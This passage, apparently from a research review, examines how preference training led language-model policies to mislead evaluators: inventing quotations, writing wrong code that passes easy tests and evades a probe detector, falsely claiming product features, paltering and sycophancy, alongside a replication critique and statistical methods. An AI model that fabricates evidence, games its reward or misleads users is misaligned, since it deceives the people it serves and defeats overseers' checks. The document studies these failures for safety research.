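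Both policies invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained policy's evidence more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, both policies chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more funds. The starting policy offered only general reasoning. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. The evaluator agreed with the trained policy, citing the statistics.

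Wen and colleagues call this evidence fabricated, but their example doesn't include the passage, so a reader can't check whether the quotations are invented. Either way, the quotations don't support the answer, because they are about national economies, not publishers' income. Someone who checked only whether the quotations were in the passage could miss this.

Real quotations can mislead as well. When a question asked whether characters in a story were robots or aliens, both policies wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story. The evaluator of the starting policy's answer noticed that the quotation didn't rule out robots, but the evaluator of the trained policy's answer thought that answer had provided the necessary evidence.

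*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a newer experiment, directly counted the claims that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented when rewarded for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward was explicitly for persuasion and no people took part, so the result shows how readily such a reward encourages fabrication, but not whether people would believe the claims.

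Programs also became harder to judge. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For one problem, the starting policy had put its faulty logic into a short function called "check", where the evaluator quickly found the mistake. The trained policy wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions, so the evaluator relied on tests, and the program passed all of them. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program.

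That example is evidence against the idea that the trained policy's wrong programs were just closer to being right. But Wen and colleagues give only selected examples, and in another one the trained policy's program passed more of the APPS tests than the starting policy's (44.7% compared with 34.2%). An average over all the wrong programs would show which pattern is typical.

Evaluators also often began by looking for code that might read past the end of a list, a common mistake that is easy to spot. The trained policy wrote such code less often, even when its programs were wrong for other reasons. Making fewer of these mistakes is an improvement, but it left evaluators without one of the clues they had used to identify incorrect programs.

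### A detector that missed the wrong programs

If people can't recognize wrong outputs, a developer might look for signs of them in the policy's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that experimenters had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. This score means that the probe would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of programs, one flawed and one sound, 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

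A similar probe did little better than guessing on programs from the policy trained with the two-test reward, even after the experimenters tried many settings. They conclude that a method's success on I-Sophistry doesn't show that it will work on U-Sophistry. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has to recognize when to write flawed code, and a probe can detect that internal distinction. A policy that has simply learned a style that passes easy tests may have no internal signal that a particular program is wrong.

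### What the study leaves open

Wen and colleagues note that they studied only two tasks, with evaluators of similar ability and a single time limit in each, and that people with more expertise or more time might have caught many of the errors. They also note that the evaluators judged only overall correctness, and that evaluators who gave more detailed feedback, such as comments on individual steps, might be harder to mislead.

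The three-minute limit matters most for questions, because it kept evaluators from reading the passage that would have settled the answer. Wen and colleagues argue that short limits are realistic because developers often rely on ratings from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each one. The false positive rates are therefore more relevant to quick ratings than to careful review.

They also doubt that developers would notice the problem by reading a few samples, because developers can be misled in the same way. A consistent argument for the wrong option looks much like one for the right option, and telling them apart takes time that these evaluators didn't have.

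## Re-examining the human study: code, replication and reply

Wen and colleagues published their training code, and the most detailed criticism of the study comes from researchers who tried to build on it. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to repeat the experiment with feedback from AI instead of people. The project began during Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Chandna later led the experiments and Carroll advised. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025. A revised version, which ICLR (2026) dates April 27, 2026, is on the conference's blog track. The organizers run the track partly in response to what they call a reproducibility crisis in machine learning.

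Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment shows little about how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, had already described manipulative behaviour in models trained on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### A policy that always chose the same letter

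The first sign of trouble came when Chandna and colleagues ran the published code on the reading-comprehension task. The trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, nearly always A in some runs and B in others. Even before preference training, the starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released answered B to 88.5% of questions, which they hadn't known.

A policy that always answers B is right whenever B is correct, so its accuracy stays near 50% if the correct answers are evenly divided between the letters. It can earn more reward only by writing better arguments for B, so preference training would make its arguments more persuasive without changing its accuracy, which is what the human study found. It isn't known whether the trained policies that people judged had the same habit, but the reruns make it likely.

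### What the policy could read

Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut off each passage at 482 tokens during training. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, so the policy typically read less than a tenth of the text. Some cutting was unavoidable because the Llama 2 model in the study can read at most 4,096 tokens, but the limit was only about an eighth of that.

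To find out how often the missing text mattered, they gave GPT-4o each question with both the full and the shortened passage, and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It chose the right option from the full passage more than 90% of the time, so it seems to have understood the questions. But "unambiguously" is a strict standard, because a shortened passage can make one option more likely without proving it.

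If these figures are right, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score about 56% or 57%. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the policy couldn't learn to be right and so learned to be persuasive. The claim that it couldn't learn to be right is slightly too strong, because it could learn something about correctness, though probably not much. Accuracy rose in the control run, where only the correct option earned a reward, and Wen and colleagues cite this as a sign that their training code worked. If the control used the same shortened passages, the policy must have learned from the few answerable questions, from partial evidence, or from clues in the wording of the options.

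### What the reward models could read

During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but not the passage. They therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could favour the right option only if its wording revealed that it was right.

The tolerance for random errors that Rad and colleagues described depends on correct answers earning more on average than wrong ones. A reward model without the passage gives right and wrong options about the same reward if they are argued equally well, so it barely favors correct answers. It may still reward fluency, confidence and apparent evidence. A policy that hasn't read the relevant pages can easily supply that evidence by inventing a quotation, and nothing in the reward discourages this.

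The task-specific reward model had also learned without the passages. Its training data came from an earlier experiment on debate, and the first author of the human study told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in that experiment couldn't read the whole story either. But those judges could follow an exchange of arguments, and a tool showed them which quotations really appeared in the story. The reward model had neither the exchange nor the tool, so it could learn little except what accepted arguments tend to sound like.

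Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper, by Wen and colleagues, never mentions these restrictions. That isn't quite right for the reward models, because a table in the paper's appendix lists their inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy the beginning of it, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand. The paper doesn't mention that the code shortened the passages.

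If the control run used the same shortened passages, shortening them wasn't enough to make the outputs as misleading as they became with the reward models. This suggests that the reward models were the main cause, although the control's weak arguments make the comparison less clean.

### Shortened programming problems

In the programming task, the code limited the problem description and the program to 384 tokens each. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every description and then truncated it to the limit. The marker disappeared from roughly 30% of the descriptions, though their summary gives about 35%. They also found that some of the benchmark's own sample solutions were longer than the program limit.

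A program that exceeds the limit is cut off and fails its tests, so the reward favours compact code. A policy that can't see the end of a description may also add branches for special cases that the missing part might mention. Either habit would make programs harder to read, as the trained policy's wrong programs were.

These limits don't easily explain why the wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests. The two-test reward explains that more directly. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened text accounted for most of the effect on programs. Their criticism is much stronger for the reading task.

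### Three sets of training results

Chandna and colleagues then trained policies on the reading task with the general reward model. Using roughly the original settings, they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. The disagreement is therefore about what caused this pattern.

For the next run they changed several things at once:

- They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can read up to 128,000 tokens.
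- They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model.
- They had the policy reason before choosing an option. The original policy chose first and then justified its choice.
- They rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new ones ask for a low score when the answer is wrong and warn against trusting quotations that a checker hasn't matched to the story.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. The policy also favoured one letter less heavily. Accuracy recorded during training went from 36% to 70%, with a dip in the first 75 steps, when more responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. The 36% is below chance for two options, probably because responses with no readable answer counted as wrong.

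This is good evidence that preference training can make a small model more accurate on this task when the information is available, but it doesn't show which change caused the improvement. For instance, the warning about unmatched quotations makes invented evidence less likely to be rewarded, and the original reward model had no such protection. The starting accuracy of 49% is also low for a model that could read the whole story, so some of the gain may come from training the policy to use a reading ability it already had.

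Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation to isolate the effect of the missing information. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and removed them from the reward model's input. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return.

### Whether missing information explains the effect

Chandna and colleagues write that their results show the exploitation of the reward model is entirely due to the missing information. Their ablation contradicts this. If missing information were enough to produce the pattern, restoring the fault should have brought the pattern back, but it did not.

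| Model and prompts | Passages | Accuracy, before → after | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New | Shortened for the policy, absent for the reward model | Stayed near 50% | No |
| New | Full for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Original | Full for both | Not tested | Not tested |

The first two rows differ in the model and the prompts, so at least one of these must have contributed to the pattern, unless the difference is due to chance. The second and third rows differ only in the passages, which have a very large effect on accuracy. Nobody has tested the combination in the last row, which would show whether full passages alone are enough to remove the pattern. An average passage is too long for Llama 2, but an experimenter could approximate this test by using only the shorter stories, or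 by raising the limit from 482 tokens to nearly 4,096.

Chandna and colleagues argue that the original model would probably have exploited the reward less if it had been able to read the passages, because it would have gained so much by being right. This prediction is plausible, but they didn't run the experiment. They also didn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts, though they point out that either explanation would make the original result look fragile. If the newer model removed the pattern, the result may not apply to other models, and if the prompts did, it may not hold when the setup is made slightly more realistic.

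The ablation offers limited reassurance because a fall in accuracy is a poor test for exploitation in this task. A policy that can't tell which of two options is right will score about 50% however much it optimizes its arguments. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original runs, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a few hundred questions, so the absence of a fall in one later run is weak evidence against exploitation.

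The human study's main finding was that approval rose while correctness hardly changed, so it also didn't depend on accuracy falling. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, that run had the same widening gap between the proxy and true quality, and it was free of reward hacking only under a narrow definition. People might have found that run's arguments more convincing than the starting policy's, but only a new round of human evaluations could show whether they did.

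In the new runs, supplying the missing information raised accuracy by more than 20 points, so its absence probably explains why the policy failed to become more accurate. The runs don't show how much of the increase in persuasiveness had the same cause.

### What the critics did not repeat

Chandna and colleagues recruited no evaluators. They argue that a policy that doesn't exploit its reward model is unlikely to exploit people, because Wen and colleagues describe the effect on people as a generalization from the training reward. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same doubtful test for exploitation.

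They also didn't rerun the training with the task-specific reward model. They expect the same faults to matter there, and they are probably right, because that reward model was never given a passage, even during its own training. But the omission is important because the evaluators' error rate rose most in that setting.

For programming, they tested the released starting policy, which solved about 35% of problems, similar to the original study. They didn't repeat the preference training with longer limits. One reason for these omissions was that each run with full passages took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and they could run only one at a time.

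Chandna and colleagues call this evidence "not comprehensive" in the LessWrong version of their post. In the ICLR version, they add that the bugs are enough by themselves to threaten the study's conclusions. Whether the bugs are enough depends on which conclusion is being considered.

### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong version by Chandna and colleagues ends with a reply from the researchers who ran the human study, which the ICLR version omits. In it, they defend the realism of the training and the claim that nobody intended the policies to mislead people.

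The original authors defend the realism of their setup by saying that truncating inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used. Leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't. This is a fair point about truncation in general, but a limit that occasionally removes the end of a document is quite different from one that removes the information needed for nearly nine questions in ten. A developer who knew that a limit was removing that much would probably change the limit or the task.

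In their reply, the original authors also defend withholding the passage from the reward models. They argue that this imitates realistic supervision, because people with little time can't check a long source for every answer. They note that earlier experiments on overseeing AI also gave judges less information than the models being judged.

This is the stronger half of the defence, because annotators often do rate claims they haven't checked. But even a hurried person with the document can look up a quotation, which the reward models couldn't do. The human study's evaluators could search the whole passage, and the people who provided labels for the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The training signal was therefore weaker than either group, and it's hard to call it a straightforward imitation of rushed annotators.

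On intention, the original authors say that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive anyone. They argue that intention is a matter of degree, and that using a reward that a policy can exploit shouldn't automatically count as intending the result, since that standard would also cover ordinary preference models and word-overlap scores. They describe the reward models' flaws as part of the design of a "model organism", a model built to study a problem under controlled conditions.

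In their paper, Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with studies that used rewards "designed to be hacked", and said that the behaviour they studied "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reader would not have expected reward models that had no access to the source text. If the authors chose this flaw deliberately, their experiment is closer to those other studies than they suggested. If they overlooked it, the behaviour was unintended, but the practice wasn't standard.

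The policy received the same rewards in both cases, so the argument over intention doesn't affect what the experiment can predict. That depends on how closely the training resembled what developers do. Some developers may well train on judgments from people or models that can't check the answers, and the study is a relevant warning for them. It's less relevant to developers whose annotators and reward models can see the sources.

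### People were misled, but the cause is uncertain

The dispute concerns two claims that the study's title combines. One is that people misjudged the trained policies' outputs more often than those of the starting policies. The re-examination barely weakens this claim. A fault in the training code can explain how the arguments became so convincing, but they still convinced people.

The fault makes this finding more striking. If the policies were also given shortened passages when they wrote the outputs for evaluation, they usually had less than a tenth of the text. They still persuaded evaluators who had the full text on screen but too little time to use it.

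The other claim is that ordinary preference training produces such outputs. This study can't settle that for reading comprehension, because its reward models lacked information that a sensible developer would normally supply. The rerun with full passages suggests that better-informed training can improve accuracy instead. The claim is better supported for programming, but the evidence comes from ten evaluators and a reward that used two easy tests in place of human ratings.

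Even the successful rerun doesn't show that the problem goes away. The improved policy was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Suppose evaluators had accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, as they did in the original study with the general reward model. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers wrongly accepted would fall from about 24% to about 20%, even though evaluators had become much worse at spotting wrong answers.

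A direct test would give the policy and the reward model the full passages, train with several random seeds, and have new evaluators judge outputs from before and after training. Nobody appears to have published such a replication. *RLHS* (2025) also tested preference-trained models on people, but its design differed. Participants rated an assistant's advice in an online marketplace, and some received more information before rating it.

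## Human ratings checked against later outcomes

Many questions people ask an assistant, such as which television to buy, have no answer key. But experimenters can measure how decisions based on the assistant's advice turn out. People can rate an interaction, learn how their decision turned out, and then rate the interaction again. The experimenter compares both ratings with the decision's measured payoff, which serves as the gold standard.

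*RLHS*, from a group at Princeton, uses this design. Its premise is that an immediate rating is partly a forecast. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant rates it according to what they expect from the purchase, which the assistant helped shape. A policy can therefore earn higher ratings by making people too optimistic.

### A simulated shop

Each scenario offers three products of the same type. A product has a price and eight features, which the assistant can see in a table but the customer can't. The customer needs one particular feature and wants to pay as little as possible. The payoff, called utility, is:

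- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price paid

In one scenario, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but the table didn't specify its resolution. Buying C earns a utility of 1, and buying A earns 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A policy trained on immediate feedback described B as having 8K resolution and being the most affordable choice, so the customer bought it. A policy trained with hindsight recommended C.

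The training used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in place of people. The model played a customer who consulted the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. It compared the shops on the conversations alone for immediate feedback, and after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement for hindsight feedback. The policies trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

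With immediate feedback, a Llama 2 policy reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71, worse than if the simulated customers had bought nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility was 0.18. Hindsight still helped when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes (utility 0.12). According to the paper, this is because errors in a simulated outcome don't depend on what the policy told the customer, so the policy can't gain by causing them.

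### What 200 people concluded

The experimenters then recruited 200 people online and assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama 3 policy trained on immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about prices, or make their decision, and they received replies that the policies had generated beforehand.

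After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
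| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (standard deviation) | −0.16 (0.87) | 0.43 (0.60) |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction ratings for the two policies differed by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so they did not show which policy was better. For the policy trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with utility (p = 0.47).

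The table contains enough information to estimate how many people bought the wrong product. Let f be the share of participants whose product lacked the required feature, and let S be the amount that successful purchases add to average utility. For the policy trained on immediate feedback:

S − f = −0.16

The average of the squared utilities is 0.87² + 0.16², or about 0.78. Each failed purchase has a squared utility of 1, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so f + S is at least 0.78. Combined with the mean utility, this gives f ≥ 0.47. A similar argument gives f ≤ 0.52, so about half of these participants bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. With the other policy, the share was between 6% and 15%.

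The human study compared two kinds of training but didn't include the starting policy, so the evidence that immediate feedback made a policy worse than it was before training comes from the simulations. The 100 participants for each policy saw replies to the same ten scenarios, so the very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility) overstate how much independent evidence there is. The paper reports, however, that the hindsight policy was consistently ahead across scenarios.

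### How a simulated purchase differs from a real one

Participants received $1.10 for about five minutes' work, regardless of what they bought. They weren't spending their own money, and the experimenters set the requirement. In the QuALITY and APPS study, by contrast, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Real shoppers can also read product pages and reviews, but these participants depended completely on the assistant. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often a false claim about a television would lead to a bad purchase. It is more realistic for advice that users can't easily check.

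The second rating adds less evidence than it seems to, because hindsight ratings and regret rates mostly confirm that people noticed the failure they had just been told about. Someone who learns that their television lacks the one feature they needed has an obvious reason to lower their rating and return the television. If only the people who bought the wrong product changed their ratings, the overall average fall of 1.09 points means that those people lowered theirs by about 2 points on average.

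People also can't regret a loss they never discover. In a simulated conversation about dishwashers, a policy trained with hindsight told a customer that option A, at $950, was the only one with adjustable racks. Option B had them too and cost $770. The customer bought A, which met the requirement, and had no apparent reason to complain. The utility formula reflects the loss, because 770/950 is 0.81.

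For a television, a single fact reveals most of the outcome. Other advice may take years to prove good or bad. *RLHS* includes a bound on the error from judging too early. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. If an evaluator stops after N steps, the measured difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most:

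γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10. The bound falls to 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a short wait may resolve very little of the uncertainty when consequences are spread over a long time.

### Which misleading statements cost the most

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same shop to compare the assistant's responses before and after training, which the human study had not done. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The study varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the required feature, the share of responses claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% with the starting Llama 3 policy to 67.9% with the trained policy. When the feature was unspecified, the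 share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The experimenters also asked the policies multiple-choice questions about the products. The answers suggested that the trained policy had not become much more confused about which products had the feature. After training, its statements to customers depended less on that information.

They then had a judge look for four kinds of statement in each reply:

- **Empty rhetoric:** fluent language with no substance.
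- **Weasel words:** vague qualifiers, such as "may" or "some", that avoid a firm statement.
- **Paltering:** true statements that mislead by leaving something out.
- **Unverified claims:** confident assertions without evidence.

To estimate what each kind cost customers, they fitted a linear regression:

utility = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + error

Each of E, W, P and U is 1 if the reply contains the corresponding kind of statement and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient is the average difference in utility associated with one kind of statement when the other three stay the same.

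| Kind of statement | Coefficient before training | Coefficient after training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Only paltering became associated with a greater loss per reply. The change for unverified claims was not statistically significant. But Liang and colleagues report that unverified claims became 55.6% more frequent and paltering 57.8%, so the total loss associated with unverified claims probably grew too.

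One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the policy correctly named the cheapest product that had one, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 product as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and its bagless design. It didn't mention that the product's filter type was unspecified.

The regression doesn't show that paltering caused the losses. Paltering can conceal the most when the cheapest product lacks the required feature, and a bad purchase is also more likely in those scenarios. The formula has no term for what the products were like, so the paltering coefficient may include some of this effect. The purchase decisions also seem to come from simulated customers, since the human studies in the paper only asked people to label statements or review the judge's labels.

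Those labels are uncertain too. When ten people independently checked each of 30 replies for paltering, their agreement was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11). The judge matched the majority on 70% of these replies, compared with 90% for unverified claims.

### Accuracy of timed graders

Satisfaction in hindsight is still subjective. The 2024 mathematics study by Kirchner and colleagues used a more objective measure, how accurately people graded solutions under a time limit. The graders' accuracy fell when the model was trained only for correctness and rose when it was also trained to write solutions that a small verifier accepted.

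In the main study, the experimenters collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 graders, then removed four graders whose results were no better than chance. Each grader saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint, so someone who accepted everything would be right half the time, and accuracy couldn't rise just because the policy had solved more problems. The graders never learned whether their verdicts were right, and each worked for at most four hours to limit practice and fatigue.

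Graders were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the experimenters classified solutions by their final answers. A grader who followed the instructions and rejected a muddled argument with the right final answer would therefore have been counted as wrong. Since solutions became largely unintelligible late in correctness-only training, this mismatch could exaggerate the fall in graders' accuracy, though it wouldn't explain why they also became slower.

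The experimenters also left out problems where the policy's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore describe problems that the policy sometimes gets wrong. Graders might do better or worse on a typical set of questions, many of which the policy always solves.

A pilot study included a policy rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. Graders did not become significantly more accurate at judging its solutions over three rounds. But the ten graders worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

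### Changing minds and getting facts right

Political opinions usually have no correct value, but an experimenter can measure how much a conversation changes them and separately check what the model said. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

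To make models more persuasive, the experimenters trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief. They used it for best-of-n sampling, generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and choosing the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. They also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

With open Llama models, choosing replies by reward to optimize for persuasion increased persuasion by 2.32 points and slightly reduced the share of accurate claims, by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning increased accuracy by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

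Two versions of GPT-4o differed far more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI changed between the two, so this comparison can't show what caused the differences.

Percentages also do not show how many false claims a person hears. In the conditions the experimenters estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. Across all conditions, models made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which an average of 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

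False claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the experimenters told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims (2.5 points) but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the increase was so small. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to the number of claims. Across their prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But choosing replies by reward added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At that rate, the added claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so most of it must have come from something else.

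A language model with web search scored 466,769 claims out of 100 and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The method can detect false statements, but it would largely miss paltering, which misleads people with claims that may each be true.

As a measure, attitude change doesn't depend on what people think of the assistant, but it doesn't show whether they ended up better informed. A month after participants' conversations with an ordinary GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The experimenters warn that people outside a paid survey may not be willing to have long political discussions with a model.

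### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company has ratings but no measure of outcomes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

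Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. These results and most of OpenAI's automated tests were positive, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and began to withdraw it within days.

The experts had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the ratings, but OpenAI reports that their concerns were about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its account gives no figures for the ratings or the experts' assessments, so the size of the disagreement is unknown, and its explanation of the cause is tentative. The users were ordinary customers rather than paid annotators, a distinction that matters to the critics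 of the QuALITY study.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Immediate and later effects can differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users put them in a better mood during conversations than one designed to avoid one. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the users' longer-term psychosocial health didn't improve.

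*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Their well-being did not improve. These were real decisions, unlike those in the simulated shop, but well-being depends on so much else that measuring it can't show which advice was bad.

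Waiting to measure long-term satisfaction also helps only if users find out that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate fell well below average when users had acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages that didn't reflect their own wishes, and these users often showed signs of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

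## How much of a measured gap is real: statistical checks

An experimenter who has both ratings and a gold standard still has to rule out other explanations for a gap between them. The evaluators may only have become more lenient, or their error rates may have been measured on outputs unlike those the policy now writes. The gold standard, the sample or the ratings may also be unreliable. A small calculation often shows how much each could matter.

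### Leniency and discrimination

In the worked example in the opening section, evaluators accept 80% of correct outputs before and after training, but their false positive rate rises from 40% to 64%. They may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or merely more generous. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that an evaluator forms an impression of each output's quality and accepts the output if the impression is above some threshold. Impressions of correct and wrong outputs each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread but different averages. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, has the name d′ ("d-prime"):

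d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. An evaluator with a d′ of 0 can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Lowering the threshold for acceptance raises both the true and false positive rates but doesn't change d′.

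| Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 1.10 | 40 points |
| 80% | 64% | 0.48 | 16 points |
| 95% | 64% | 1.29 | 31 points |

The evaluators in the worked example go from the first row to the second, so their discrimination falls by more than half. An evaluator who went from the first row to the third would accept as many wrong outputs as they do after training, but would have become slightly better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A higher false positive rate alone therefore doesn't show that evaluators have become worse at judging. If the evaluators in the worked example had only become more lenient, they would have accepted about 93% of correct outputs after training.

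The last column is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is lower in the third row than in the first, although d′ is higher. J measures how informative the verdicts are at the evaluator's current threshold, while d′ measures the evaluator's underlying ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

This calculation can be done roughly for the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues if we assume that 35% were correct both before and after training, and that the published false positive rates (29.6% before, 47.9% after) hold for all wrong programs. Before training, wrong acceptances then account for about 19 points of the 31.3% error rate and wrong rejections for the other 12, which means evaluators accepted about 65% of correct programs. Wrong rejections hardly changed after training, so d′ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.45, whereas leniency alone would have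 left it the same. Stricter instructions can make up for leniency, but they can't restore an evaluator's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

d′ depends on the outputs as well as the evaluators, so it can fall even if the evaluators haven't changed. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. The study compared different models, not one policy before and after training, but the result suggests that a policy's mistakes can become harder to detect just because the policy has improved.

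Leniency is difficult to rule out here because the checkers also accepted nearly all the correct solutions by strong models. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of the weaker model's correct solutions, d′ would stay the same only if it accepted 99.7% of the stronger model's. Distinguishing 99.7% from 98% takes hundreds of correct solutions, so d′ is unreliable when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

### Correcting approval with old error rates

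If an experimenter knows how often an evaluator errs, it seems possible to work backwards from approval to correctness. The earlier formula for the share of criteria that a gold judge accepts works for approval rates too. Solving it for correctness gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

correctness = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

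After training, the evaluators in the worked example approve 72% of outputs, but only 50% are correct. With the rates measured before training, the correction gives (72 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 80% correct. With the rates measured after training, it gives (72 − 64) / (80 − 64), or 50%. The old rates give the wrong answer because training raised the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators approve from 40% to 64%, which is the effect the study is meant to measure.

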